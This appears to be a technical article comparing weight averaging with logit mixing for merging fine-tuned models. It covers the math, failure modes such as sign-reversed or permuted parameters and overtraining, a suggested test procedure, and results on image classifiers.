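| (1.75, 1.25) and (1.25, 1.75) | 2.1875 and 2.1875 | 2.1875 | 2.25 |
| (1, 1) and (2, 2) | 1 and 4 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
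| (1, 2) and (2, 2) | 2 and 4 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the specialists are half as far apart as in the first, and the gap is a quarter as large, at 0.0625. The last row shows the sign reversal that Shi and colleagues describe for attention layers, and the same formula applies.

The first row also shows that the merged model can differ from both specialists even when they agree exactly. Izmailov and colleagues point out that the gap shrinks faster than the difference between the models as the distance falls, but this is little help for a prompt on which the specialists agree. A medicine model merged from two specialists that both give the right dose could give a different one, and testing only the specialists would not reveal it.

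### When the match is exact

In the fourth row only u differs, and merging and mixing give exactly the same output. The same happens in a language model when the specialists differ only in the final linear layer. Their shared earlier layers then turn the text into the same internal representation h, and the specialists' logits are W₁h and W₂h. Averaging the two matrices gives ((1−a)W₁ + aW₂)h, which is the average of the logits however far apart W₁ and W₂ are.

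Wortsman and colleagues warn programmers, however, that many language models use the same matrix to read in tokens and to produce the final scores. Changing that matrix also changes h, so the match is no longer exact.

Wortsman and colleagues also give an exact formula for the general case. Let c(t) be the curvature of a logit at the point a fraction t of the way from θ₁ to θ₂. The mixed logit minus the merged logit is the integral of c(t)·w(t) from t = 0 to t = 1, where w(t) is the smaller of (1−a)t and a(1−t). The function w(t) is zero at both specialists and largest at the merged model, so curvature near the merged model contributes most to the difference. The distance between the specialists matters only because logits usually curve more along a longer path. Even if the specialists are far apart, the mixed and merged logits are equal when every logit changes linearly between them.

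### Averaging adapters

The two-parameter formula reappears when the specialists are adapters, because each adapter is a product BA. Only averaging the products is equivalent to averaging the full models, and averaging the factors separately introduces an error:

average of products − product of averages = a(1−a)(B₂ − B₁)(A₂ − A₁).

This error is in addition to the gap between merging and mixing. It can also depend on which signs training happens to produce, because reversing the signs of both B and A leaves their product unchanged, as with the attention matrices. If an adapter is merged with its sign-reversed copy, averaging the two products returns the same adapter, while averaging the factors with equal coefficients returns zero. A developer who wants the Taylor argument to apply to the full models should therefore average the products, as follows.

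1. Check that all the adapters were trained on the same reference model, and note the scaling factor that the software applies to each.
2. For each layer, multiply B by A for each specialist and apply its scaling factor.
3. Multiply each result by the specialist's coefficient and add them up.
4. Add the sum to the reference model's matrix for that layer.

The result is an ordinary model of the original size. We can instead keep the average as an adapter by placing (1−a)B₁ and aB₂ side by side in one wide matrix and stacking A₁ on top of A₂ in one tall matrix, with any scaling factors included in the B matrices. The product of these two matrices is exactly (1−a)B₁A₁ + aB₂A₂. The coefficients go only on the B matrices because applying them to both factors would square them. Two adapters with an inner dimension of 16 become one with an inner dimension of 32. The main advantage of averaging the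 factors separately is that the inner dimension would stay at 16.

Weight averaging and output mixing both reproduce the specialists at a = 0 and a = 1, so testing the merged model at those values cannot show which operation the software performed. A test with a sign-reversed copy at a = 0.5 can distinguish the two operations.

### Logits or probabilities

The Taylor argument works for any smooth output. Izmailov and colleagues apply it to outputs such as the probability of a class, and Wortsman and colleagues compare merging with averaged logits. The argument shows equally well that merging approximates averaging logits or averaging probabilities, depending on which output it is applied to.

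Both conclusions can hold because averaging logits and averaging probabilities also differ only by an amount on the order of the squared distance. Suppose the first of two tokens has a logit 1 higher than the second's in one specialist and 3 higher in the other. Averaging the logits gives a lead of 2 and a probability of about 0.881 for the first token, while averaging the probabilities gives about 0.842. If the leads are 1.5 and 2.5, the results are about 0.881 and 0.871. Halving the difference between the leads reduces the disagreement from 0.039 to 0.010, again to about a quarter.

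The Taylor argument alone therefore doesn't determine which kind of mixing a merged model resembles more, because that depends on how the logits curve between the specialists. If they hardly curve, as when only the last layer differs, merging matches logit mixing. Otherwise, a developer has to measure which kind is closer. *BUMP* (2026) defines the two methods to compare, WeightMix and LogitMix, but for models trained from different random starting points, a case the argument does not cover.

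Even a perfect match with logit mixing would not make the merged model optimal for the combined reward. The model would have the same errors as token-by-token mixing, and it would give one objective too much weight if the developer ignored a difference between the specialists' KL penalties.

### Which has the lower loss

A merged model that differs from the mix may be better or worse than it. Wortsman and colleagues derive an approximation for the difference in log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. Write L(a) for the merged model's average loss at coefficient a. Then

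loss of merged model − loss of logit mix ≈ ½a(1−a) · [ −L″(a) + k²V ].

L″(a) is the curvature of the merged model's loss along the line between the specialists. If the loss dips between them like a bowl, L″ is positive and this term favours merging. V measures how much the specialists disagree. It is the variance, across possible answers, of the difference between the specialists' logits, computed under the merged model's probabilities for each text and then averaged over texts. V is never negative, so this term always favours the mix. The factor k rescales all the logits so that the model's confidence fits its accuracy.

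The variance term is small when the specialists agree or when the merged model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. It is large when the specialists disagree about answers to which the merged model gives substantial probability. This is likely at the first token of a reply to a risky request, where one specialist makes "Sure" more probable and the other makes "Sorry" more probable.

An upward-curving loss isn't enough to show that merging is better, because log loss curves upwards even when every logit follows a straight line. In that case L″ equals k²V and the two terms cancel. The difference between them therefore comes from curvature in the logits. Merging has the lower loss when that curvature pushes the merged model towards the correct answers.

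The two-parameter network shows both outcomes. Let u·v be the logit of the correct answer and 0 the logit of the only other answer. The results below use equal coefficients and k = 1.

| | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | (1, 1) and (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of logit mix | 0.127 | 0.079 |
| Loss of merged model | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Curvature term | −0.024 | −0.073 |
| Variance term | 0 | +0.097 |
| Predicted difference | −0.024 | +0.024 |
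| Actual difference | −0.027 | +0.021 |

The first pair agrees completely, so only the curvature term remains, and merging is better. The loss for the second pair is more strongly bowl-shaped, but the variance term is larger still, so the mix is better.

Wortsman and colleagues tested the formula on 21 pairs of image classifiers, with coefficients from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The pairs combined different learning rates, random seeds and data augmentation, and some included the model from before fine-tuning. For learning rates of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the predicted difference correlated strongly with the true difference and generally had the right sign. The predictions were far worse with k fixed at 1.

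The formula failed for models trained at the highest learning rate, 10⁻⁴. Wortsman and colleagues attribute the failure to how far these models had moved from the starting model. The derivation treats the curvature of the logits as constant along the line and ignores the square of the gap between merged and mixed logits. Both approximations become less accurate with distance. The exact integral still holds for such models, but computing it requires the curvature at every point on the line.

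All the models in this test learned the same classification task, so the result may not hold for specialists tuned for conflicting rewards. The formula also concerns log loss on labelled examples, and a lower log loss does not guarantee a higher reward.

### Low loss does not mean equal outputs

Another common argument in papers on merging is that models tuned from one starting point lie in the same basin, a connected region of parameters with low loss, so the straight line between them crosses no loss barrier. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) calls this the prevailing hypothesis. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) offers a proof for any two models tuned from one checkpoint, but it assumes that the basin is approximately convex, which is most of what it needs to prove. Connectedness alone isn't enough, because a straight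 line between the ends of a banana-shaped basin leaves it.

*Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) provides some direct evidence for language models. It measured loss on the line between base models and their post-trained versions, which have been trained further to follow instructions or reason, and found no sharp barriers. The loss rose towards the post-trained end, which the paper attributes to the test text, the Pile, being better suited to base models.

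Low loss along the line between two specialists' weights would make the merged model competent, but not equivalent to a mix of their outputs. Suppose the two specialists and the merged model each get 90 of 100 test questions right, and each misses a different ten. Both specialists then correctly answer the ten questions that the merged model misses. A logit mix would also get those ten right, because a token that has the highest logit in both specialists also has the highest logit in the mix.

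Conversely, if the merged logits equal the mixed logits on every text, the merged model's log loss cannot exceed the weighted average of the specialists' losses, so there is no barrier. Zhou and colleagues prove a version of this for models with equal loss. They also point out that the usual definition of a shared basin requires the models to perform about equally well on the same task. Specialists for different objectives often do not meet this requirement, even if their merged outputs closely match the mixed ones.

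Comparing accuracies has the same weakness as comparing losses. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) examined whether a merged model's accuracy correlates with an ensemble's. Even with a perfect correlation, the two could still make different predictions.

The basin argument also gives no reason to prefer one method over the other. If the specialists are close enough to stay in one basin, that closeness also makes merging their weights nearly identical to mixing their outputs, so any advantage has to come from the remaining curvature. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) nevertheless uses the argument to support mixing weights instead of outputs in models that generate motion. Its outputs are whole trajectories, and averaging those differs from averaging next-token logits.

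### Tests in trained models

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) provides the most recent direct evidence on outputs in large language models. RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The researchers recorded the log-probability of each token in a fixed set of reasoning texts, written by the base model, at successive stages of training. For most tokens, a straight line fitted these log-probabilities well, with R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, clustered near 0.8. The tokens whose probabilities changed most tended to follow straight lines most closely. For example, "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while "earlier" and "alternatively" became steadily less likely.

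The parameters also moved almost linearly during this training. These findings suggest that averaging the weights of the base and trained models would give nearly the same result as mixing their logits. They do not establish that this holds for two specialists. In the two-parameter network, suppose the reference model is (1, 1), one specialist changes only u to reach (2, 1), and the other changes only v to reach (1, 2). The output changes linearly from the reference model to each specialist, but averaging the specialists' weights gives an output of 2.25, while averaging their outputs gives 2. The gap comes entirely from the interaction between the two changes, which cannot be measured from a single training run.

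*Model of Models* (2026) averaged pairs of specialists, but these were tiny networks that represent shapes such as circles and squares. The squared error relative to the intended intermediate shape was 0.061 at the midpoint, 0.031 at the quarter points and 0.003 at the ends. This fits the factor a(1−a) fairly well. Squaring the factor predicts that the error at the quarter points will be 56% of the midpoint value, and the measured figure was 51%.

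Zhou and colleagues ran the most thorough test of two specialists. Using image models and T5, a text model, they compared the merged model's internal features, layer by layer, with the average of the specialists' features. The two sets of features pointed in almost the same direction and had similar lengths, while the specialists' own features clearly differed from each other. Small angles can still matter. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.995 differ by a tenth of that length, which for a vector of logits could be enough to change the next token.

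In further experiments on small image networks, the match was closer with more pre-training and with fine-tuning data that resembled the pre-training data. The length of fine-tuning mattered less. Making the two fine-tuning tasks more similar had almost no effect, which is encouraging for developers whose objectives conflict. Rame and colleagues, however, expect directly opposed rewards to drive the specialists further apart, which would increase the error. The two views are compatible if two tasks can differ greatly without pulling the parameters in opposite directions.

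An earlier result by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues seems to contradict this evidence. They replaced fine-tuned models with linear approximations based on the slope at the pre-trained model, and the approximations performed worse than the real models. Zhou and colleagues reply that they claim only approximate linearity. The Taylor expansion suggests why the approximations can fail where merging succeeds. If the curvature is a constant c, extending the slope from one end of a line to the other gives an error of ½c, while merging and mixing differ by only ⅛c at the midpoint. Merging can therefore tolerate about four times as much curvature for the same error.

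Zhou and colleagues left a full study of large language models to future work. The RLVR results partly fill that gap, but they come from one model tracked through training. Neither study compares the logits of a merged language model with the mixed logits of two specialists tuned for conflicting rewards.

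## How to tell whether a weight average will fail

A merged model can be much worse than both of the specialists it combines. When this happens, it usually scores badly on every objective, whereas an ordinary compromise does worse on one objective but better on another. The specialists' parameters may not correspond, or training may have moved the specialists too far apart. Even a merged model that works well can fall short of the best possible balance between objectives.

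### Parameters that do not correspond

Two models can compute the same function with different parameters. In the two-parameter network with output u·v·x, for example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same output, but their equal average gives zero. Unequal coefficients also shrink the output. If the second model has a coefficient of a, both averaged parameters are 1 − 2a, and the output is (1 − 2a)²·x. At a = 0.25, the merged model's output is a quarter of what either original model gives.

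The same thing happens in an attention layer if one model's query and key matrices have the opposite signs to the other's. The product of these matrices determines how much each token attends to the others, and merging multiplies it by (1 − 2a)². At a = 0.5 the product is zero, so each token attends equally to every token available to it.

Shi and colleagues tried this with two T5-large language models, one tuned for relevance and the other for factuality. With the models as trained, weight averaging and logit mixing gave similar trade-off curves. They then reversed the query and key matrices in the last two layers of one model, which does not change what it computes. The curve for weight averaging fell noticeably below that for logit mixing, which depends only on the models' outputs.

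Two networks can also compute the same function with their neurons in different orders, and averaging their weights can then change that function. Suppose a network has two positive inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its first hidden neuron outputs x₁, its second outputs x₂, and the network adds the first value to three times the second, giving x₁ + 3x₂. Swapping the two neurons, along with their connections, doesn't change this result. But in the equal average of the two versions, each neuron outputs half of x₁ plus half of x₂ and has an output weight of 2, so the network gives 2x₁ + 2x₂ and no longer distinguishes between the inputs. A layer of only ten neurons can be arranged in more than 3.6 million equivalent ways, so two separately trained networks are very unlikely to have their neurons in the same order.

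Specialists tuned from one reference model inherit the same signs and the same order, so these mismatches are rare among them. A developer can check for mismatches without running the models by subtracting the reference model's version of each matrix from the specialist's and dividing the size of the difference by the size of the reference version, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This ratio is 2 for a sign-reversed matrix. It is typically about 1.4 for a matrix of similar size from an unrelated model, because two unrelated matrices with many entries are nearly at right angles. Ordinary fine-tuning normally gives a small fraction of 1.

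### Different starting points

The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) ranks a shared pretrained starting point as the most important condition for a low loss barrier between language models. The intuitive reason, according to *Task Vector Descent* (2026), is that fine-tuned models share a long training history and differ only by the last update. The paper also cautions that this does not make every pair safe to merge.

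Removing the mismatch between their parameters may still allow models with different starting points to merge. In 2023, Rame and colleagues judged that methods for reordering neurons had brought only moderate success. Li (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, transformed both models at once, without changing what they compute, until loss stayed low along the straight line between them. For medium-sized language models, this brought the loss barrier on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, close to zero. Mismatched parameters therefore seem to account for most of the barrier in these models. But low loss on Wikipedia articles does not establish that a merged model keeps a specialist's tuned behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests.

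A shared starting point may not help if it is an untrained network. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained two policies to control a simulated running robot, starting both from the same initial parameters but using a different scripted teacher for each. It then averaged the two policies and measured total reward per episode by each teacher's standard. The table gives means over five training runs.

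| Coefficient of teacher B's policy | Teacher A's return | Teacher B's return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 0.4 | 1,029 | 636 |
| 0.5 | 820 | 498 |
| 0.6 | 896 | 546 |
| 0.8 | 2,428 | 1,548 |

Both teachers' returns drop sharply in the middle of the merging range. At a merging coefficient of 0.5, each return is about a third of its average at 0.2 and 0.8. If merging produced a compromise, one teacher's return would rise as the other's fell.

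The results leave out the two unmerged policies, so they do not show how far the merged ones fall below them. A welfare score that Adikari and colleagues use elsewhere gives a rough idea of the gap. It counts the worse-off teacher's return twice as heavily as the other's. Their own method trains policies for several balances, and its best compromise on the same task scores 4,886. By the same formula, the equal average scores about 605, and any merged policy in the table scores no more than about 1,840. This comparison somewhat favours their method, because its score comes from the best of several policies.

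One teacher weighted two components of the reward 60 to 40 and the other weighted them 40 to 60, so strong conflict between the objectives doesn't explain the failure. Adikari and colleagues suggest that averaging depends on fine-tuned models staying in one linearly connected region, and their policies had no pretraining to keep them there. Rame and colleagues averaged a risky and a cautious policy for a walking humanoid, following a recipe that starts from a shared pretrained model, and the merged policies earned more than the weighted average of the two original policies' rewards. The two studies also used different robots and training methods, so pretraining may not be the only reason their results differed.

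These results are weak evidence about language models, which begin tuning after extensive pretraining and choose tokens instead of continuous movements. But they show that starting from identical parameters is not enough to make a merge work.

### Long training

A weight average can fail when its specialists train for too long, even if they start from the same pretrained model. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) tuned adapters on Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters, training one specialist each for mathematics, code, following instructions, multilingual text and safety. They found the number of training steps that minimized each specialist's loss on held-out examples, then saved versions trained for between a quarter and five times that number.

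An equal average of all five specialists was most accurate when each had trained for a quarter to three quarters of its own best training length. At five times the best length, average accuracy on the four objectives other than safety dropped by 14 to 23 percentage points, and accuracy on individual objectives such as mathematics fell by up to 45 points.

The loss barrier was a poor warning sign of this failure. Kozodoi and colleagues measured it for each pair of specialists as the highest loss on the line between the two models' weights, minus the average loss of the two models. The average barrier grew steadily with training but stayed below 0.35, which they call moderate. They conclude that the specialists remained in one basin and that averaging failed because it could not suppress the noise in overtrained specialists. Whether 0.35 is moderate depends on the use. If the figure is log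 loss per token in nats, a barrier of 0.35 means that the merged model gives the correct tokens about 30% less probability, on a geometric average, than the specialists do.

This definition of the barrier can also mislead when the specialists have different objectives. Suppose the loss on computer code rises steadily from 1 at the code specialist to 3 at the safety specialist. The loss has no bump between them, but the barrier is 1 because the highest loss is 3 and the average of the ends is 2. Part of the growth that Kozodoi and colleagues measured may therefore come from the specialists becoming more different rather than from the models between them getting worse. A better check is to compare each merged model's score on a single objective with the average of the specialists' scores, weighted by the same coefficient used to merge them. Rame and colleagues use this comparison for rewards.

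The barriers are for pairs of models and the accuracy results come from merges of five, but the number of models probably doesn't explain the gap between the barriers and the accuracy results. Under the Taylor argument, an equal average of five specialists departs from the mixed logits only 1.6 times as much as an equal average of two, if all the specialists are equally far apart and the curvature is the same in every direction between them.

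Longer training also weakened refusals. The equal average of 4-billion-parameter specialists refused 25.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench when the specialists were trained for their best length, and 6% when they were trained five times as long. The 25.5% may be low simply because the safety specialist had a coefficient of only one fifth, which would dilute its influence under logit mixing too. But the coefficient was the same when refusals fell to 6%, so dilution alone can't explain the drop.

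How much training is too much depends on the merging method. TIES drops small parameter changes and resolves conflicts in their signs before combining them. When it was used to merge specialists trained for three times their best length, the resulting model refused 68.5% of the requests. TIES models were also most accurate when the specialists were overtrained. A developer who plans to use a plain weighted average should save several versions of each specialist during training and try the earlier ones if the latest merge badly.

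### Opposed objectives

Strongly opposed objectives do not by themselves make a merge fail, though they could make merging less reliable if they drove the specialists further apart. Suppose tuning two specialists makes equal and opposite changes to the reference model's parameters. Their equal average is the reference model, which works as well as it did before. If the two rewards are also exact opposites and the user cares equally about both, the reference model is the best possible model, because every reply has a combined reward of zero and only the penalty for departing from the reference model matters. Logit mixing with perfect specialists also gives the reference model in this case.

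An experiment by Rame and colleagues comes close to this case. They tuned separate specialists to draw a box around small, medium or large objects described by a phrase. Tuning for small objects made performance on large ones worse. An equal average of the specialists performed about as well across all sizes as the model had before this tuning, and so did a model retrained on the combined reward. A developer who scores only the specialists and the merged models could mistake such a result for a failed merge. Scoring the reference model as well would help avoid this mistake.

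### When no merge gives the best model

The case for using weight averaging to match any target preference rests on the assumption that some choice of coefficients always gives the best attainable model. Shi and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that this can be false, even under the usual KL penalty, for which they give a small counterexample.

A model chooses among three replies, the reference model gives them equal probability, and β is 1. Each of three objectives gives a reward of 1 to its own reply and 0 to the other two. The network has a constant input of 1, three hidden neurons and three output logits. In the specialist for objective i, only neuron i is active, with a value of 1, and it connects only to reply i. Reply i therefore has a logit of 1 and the others have 0, which is exactly optimal for that objective.

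Merging the specialists with coefficients a₁, a₂ and a₃ reduces neuron i to aᵢ and its connection to reply i to aᵢ as well. The merged logits are therefore a₁², a₂² and a₃². Now suppose the user's target preference gives the objectives importance 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The best model has these same numbers as its logits, or the same numbers with a constant t added to each, since that leaves the probabilities unchanged. To match it, the coefficients would have to be

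√t, √(t + 1/3) and √(t + 2/3),

which add up to at least 1.39. The coefficients in a weighted average add up to one, so no merge gives the best model. Logit mixing gives it exactly, with coefficients of 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are typical of fine-tuned language models or that the loss is large. In the counterexample, the loss is tiny. With coefficients of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the merged model's KL divergence from the best model is about 0.0047 nats. Changing the coefficients to about 0, 0.3 and 0.7 reduces it to 0.0043.

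Shi and colleagues extend the theorem to some other penalties using a network with a single linear layer. Merging such networks is the same as averaging their logits, but those penalties require a different kind of mean. This part of the proof is therefore equally an argument against logit mixing.

Weight averaging has no general guarantee. Rame and colleagues prove that it is nearly optimal for quadratic rewards under further simplifying assumptions, which they consider reasonable when the specialists stay close together. Their broader claims rest on experiments, so they present them as working hypotheses. To find out whether averaging works for a particular pair of specialists, the developer has to test the merged model.

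### A test procedure

The procedure below follows from the definitions of the two methods and is not a published standard. It requires a few hundred prompts and a way to score responses on each objective. The prompts should include risky requests, ordinary requests and some on which the specialists agree, because a merged model can still differ from both specialists when they agree.

1. Score the two specialists, the reference model and three merged models, with a = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, on every objective. Compare each merged model's score with (1 − a) times the first specialist's score plus a times the second's.
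2. For each value of a, let the logit mix write a reply to every prompt by sampling from its full distribution. Feed the same text to the merged model. At each token, compute the KL divergence of the mix from the merged model.
3. On the same text, compute the KL divergence between the two specialists at each token. The divergence depends on the order of the models, so take the average of both directions.
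4. Add up the divergences from step 2 over each reply, then average the totals over all the replies.
5. Let each merged model write its own replies. Count how many repeat phrases or run on to the maximum length, and compare the count with those for the specialists.

Small shortfalls in step 1 may be noise, because a refusal rate near 50% measured on 200 prompts has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

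The logit mix writes the text in step 2 because a broken merged model might produce text that neither specialist would write. The divergence between the specialists in step 3 provides a scale. If the specialists differ by 0.2 nats per token and the merged model differs from the mix by 0.002, the ratio is one hundredth. For small differences, KL divergence grows with the square of the difference in logits, so this ratio means the merged model's logits are off by roughly a tenth of the distance between the specialists' logits.

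The developer can also check whether the specialists are close enough for the Taylor argument to apply. Moving each specialist's parameters halfway back towards those of the reference model will halve the distance between the specialists. If the argument applies, the divergence between the specialists should fall to about a quarter of its original value, and the divergence between merging and mixing should fall to about a sixteenth. If the divergence between merging and mixing falls much less than that, the specialists are probably too far apart.

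An average divergence of 0.002 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over a 500-token reply. The total matters more than the average because a single token can decide the whole reply. Suppose the mix begins a reply with a refusal 50% of the time and the merged model does so only 3.5% of the time, but the two agree on every later token. The divergence at the first token is about 1 nat, but the average over 500 tokens is only 0.002. A developer should therefore look at the tokens with the largest divergences, especially at the start of replies to risky requests.

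The total from step 4 also limits how much any behaviour can change. By Pinsker's inequality, if the total divergence for a prompt is D, the probability of any type of reply to that prompt differs between the two models by at most √(D/2). A total of 0.02 nats guarantees a difference of no more than 10 percentage points. For a 500-token reply, that total is an average of 0.00004 nats per token, which few merged models are likely to achieve. Most developers will have to count important behaviours, such as refusals, directly.

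Step 5 is necessary because the earlier text comes from the mix, so the merged model has sensible text to continue at each token, even if its own choices would have led it into a loop. In an extreme case, with coefficients of 5 and −4, Shi and colleagues found that a merged model only repeated the word "Start".

### Acting on the results

| Merged model's scores | Divergence from the logit mix | What to do |
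|---|---|---|
| On or above the line for every objective | Small | Use the merged model |
| On or above the line for every objective | Large | Judge the merged model on its own results and test it on more prompts |
| Below the line | Small | Change the coefficients or the specialists, or retrain for the desired balance |
| Below the line | Large | Look for a fault in the merge, and score the logit mix as an alternative |

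There is no general threshold for a small divergence. What counts as small depends on how much the developer minds a change in behaviour, which is one reason to run all the steps.

A large divergence doesn't necessarily make a merged model worse, since merged models sometimes outperform the mix. But the theory that links logit mixing to the user's target preference barely applies to such a model, so the developer has to choose its coefficients by testing them on held-out prompts.

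When the scores are low and the divergence is small, switching to logit mixing will not help, because the mix behaves almost the same as the merged model. The scores may be low because the specialists trained under different KL penalties, or because one of them has too small a coefficient. If the merged model performs about as well as the reference model, the specialists' changes may have cancelled out.

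When the scores are low and the divergence is large, mistakes in the merge are the easiest explanations to check. The adapters may come from different reference models, or the software may have averaged their factors separately. The developer can then check how far each matrix has moved, which can reveal a reversed sign or an unrelated starting point. If nothing is wrong there, the developer can merge earlier versions of the specialists. Logit mixing is the fallback if those merges also fail, provided that the mix itself scores well.

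Frequent repetition rules out a merged model even if its other results are good, because reward models sometimes give high scores to degenerate text. The developer can still test other merging coefficients, since a merge that fails at 0.5 may work at 0.25.

With three or more specialists, testing each pair is not enough. The developer should also test the equal average of all of them and the combinations users are most likely to choose.

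## Accuracy, calibration and label noise in classifiers and reward models

Classifiers and reward models allow a cleaner comparison of weight averaging and output mixing than conversational models do, because each test question has one correct answer, such as the object in a photograph or the better of two replies. In most of these experiments, researchers also trained all the models for the same objective. When two such models disagree, at least one is wrong, so a combination can beat both by cancelling their mistakes.

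### Averaging many versions of one classifier

In the best-known comparison, published in 2022, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 72 copies of CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and their captions, to classify photographs from the ImageNet dataset. Every copy started from the same parameters, but each used randomly chosen training settings, such as learning rate and training length.

An equal average of all 72 copies (a "uniform soup") includes some that trained badly. The researchers therefore also built a "greedy soup":

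1. Set aside about 2% of the training images and rank the copies by their accuracy on them.
2. Start with the best copy.
3. Add the next copy to the average if the average's accuracy on those images does not fall. Otherwise, discard that copy.
4. Repeat step 3 until no copies remain.

The greedy soup kept five copies. For comparison, the researchers mixed the logits of all 72 copies and, separately, those of a greedily chosen subset. They tested each of these combinations on ImageNet and on five shifted test sets, which show objects in less familiar forms, such as sketches.

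| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup (all 72) | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Logit mix of all 72 | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Greedy logit mix | 81.90% | 49.44% |

The comparison is fairest when both methods combine all 72 copies. Logit mixing is then 1.22 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet, and weight averaging is 0.68 points more accurate on the shifted sets. The greedy versions show the same pattern, but they can contain different copies, so part of their difference may come from the selection. Choosing copies by their ImageNet accuracy also lowered accuracy on the shifted sets for both methods.

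With larger models, logit mixing lost most of its advantage on ImageNet. For 58 fine-tuned copies of the image model ViT-G, the greedy soup scored 90.94% and the greedy logit mix 90.93%. On the shifted sets, the soup scored 85.02% and the mix 84.33%, and the soup was significantly better on four of the five. For another large model, BASIC-L, the mix led by 0.04 points on ImageNet and the soup led by 0.20 points on the shifted sets.

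Wortsman and colleagues also compared pairs of CLIP copies and found that averaging helped more when fine-tuning had moved the two copies in less similar directions. At high learning rates, which move models furthest, logit mixing did better than weight averaging, as the Taylor argument suggests. But both methods did better at moderate learning rates, so a developer gains little by choosing a high rate and relying on logit mixing to compensate.

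The same researchers ran a smaller experiment on text, fine-tuning 32 models for each of four classification tasks. The greedy soup improved on the best single T5 model by 0.1 to 1.4 points and on the best BERT model by at most 0.7. They compared soups only with single models, so the results don't show which way of combining language models is better.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group.

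Wortsman and colleagues tested calibration with 20 CLIP copies that differed only in their random seed. Averaging the copies' weights and mixing their logits both improved accuracy, but only logit mixing improved calibration. This is evidence that the merged model's logits differed from the mixed logits. Comparing accuracies may not reveal this difference because accuracy doesn't measure confidence.

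Output mixing can improve calibration because it lowers confidence where the models disagree. Suppose one model's logit for answer A is 5 higher than for answer B, while another model's logit for B is 3 higher than for A. The first model assigns A a probability of about 99%, and the second assigns B about 95%. Averaging their logits equally leaves A ahead by 1, which gives it a probability of 73%, while averaging their probabilities gives it 52%. Weight averaging produces one model that makes a single prediction, and its confidence is not guaranteed to be lower on questions where the original models disagreed.

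### Networks without a shared start

*BUMP* tests weight averaging under much harder conditions. The researchers trained 100 small ResNet-20 image classifiers from different random starting points, grouped them into 50 pairs, and reordered the neurons in one network of each pair to match the other's as closely as possible. The test images came from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The main results are for networks 16 times the standard width.

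This is a hard test for weight averaging because the networks never had parameters in common. Reordering can only pair each neuron with the most similar one available, which may still compute something rather different. In the narrowest networks, large loss barriers remained even after reordering. A poor result here would therefore be weak evidence about averaging specialists tuned from one reference model.

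The study's title refers to a small rise in accuracy near each end of the line between two networks. Moving a network's weights 10% of the way towards those of its partner raised accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points. Moving them by the same amount in a random direction did not help, nor did moving them towards a partner whose neurons had not been reordered. Further along the line, accuracy fell as the weights approached the midpoint.

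The researchers then compared the logits of the merged and mixed networks. Logit mixing moves an image's logits in a straight line from the first network's values to the second's, while weight averaging moves them along some other path. The researchers measured the angle between these two directions, starting from the first network's logits. The angle was large at small coefficients, which *BUMP* interprets as a sign that the methods produce substantially different logits there.

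That conclusion doesn't follow from the angle alone. In the Taylor argument, the gap between merging and mixing is proportional to a(1−a), while the distance that logit mixing moves the logits is proportional to a. Their ratio is proportional to 1−a, so it is largest near the first network, where the gap is close to zero. Merging and mixing can therefore give nearly identical logits there even when the angle is large.

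The second, more informative measurement is the KL divergence between the predictions of the weight-averaged networks and those of the equal logit mix, which serves as the reference. Changing the coefficient brought the averaged networks only modestly closer to the mix. A large gap remained, so weight averaging approximated logit mixing poorly for these networks.

### A hybrid of the two methods

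*BUMP* also proposes a hybrid that averages the weights of the two networks and then mixes the averaged network's outputs with those of the second network. The researchers chose the coefficients for each method by accuracy on a validation set and tested each method on other images. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) after 60 epochs of training and at convergence (250 epochs).

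| Method | Accuracy, 60 epochs | ECE, 60 epochs | Accuracy, 250 epochs | ECE, 250 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, on average | 89.99% | 2.84% | 94.96% | 3.31% |
| Weight averaging | 91.27% | 1.39% | 95.16% | 3.14% |
| Logit mixing | 92.37% | 1.37% | 95.79% | 2.60% |
| Probability averaging | 92.16% | 1.99% | 95.74% | 1.50% |
| Hybrid with logits | 92.61% | 1.02% | 95.85% | 2.56% |
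| Hybrid with probabilities | 92.42% | 2.12% | 95.82% | 1.50% |

At convergence, weight averaging achieved about a quarter of logit mixing's improvement, even with the coefficient that performed best on the validation set. The chosen average was probably close to one of the original networks, since accuracy peaks near the ends of the line between them. After 60 epochs, weight averaging achieved more than half of logit mixing's improvement.

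At convergence, the hybrid is 0.06 points more accurate than logit mixing, or about 6 images in 10,000. The hybrid has two coefficients to tune, and setting one of them to zero gives logit mixing, so it could not do worse on the validation images. It was also more accurate on the test images at both stages, which *BUMP* interprets as evidence that averaging weights adds something that mixing outputs lacks. A simpler explanation is that the averaged network is slightly more accurate than the network it replaces, so mixing it with the second network gives a slightly better result. In either case, the hybrid still has to run two networks.

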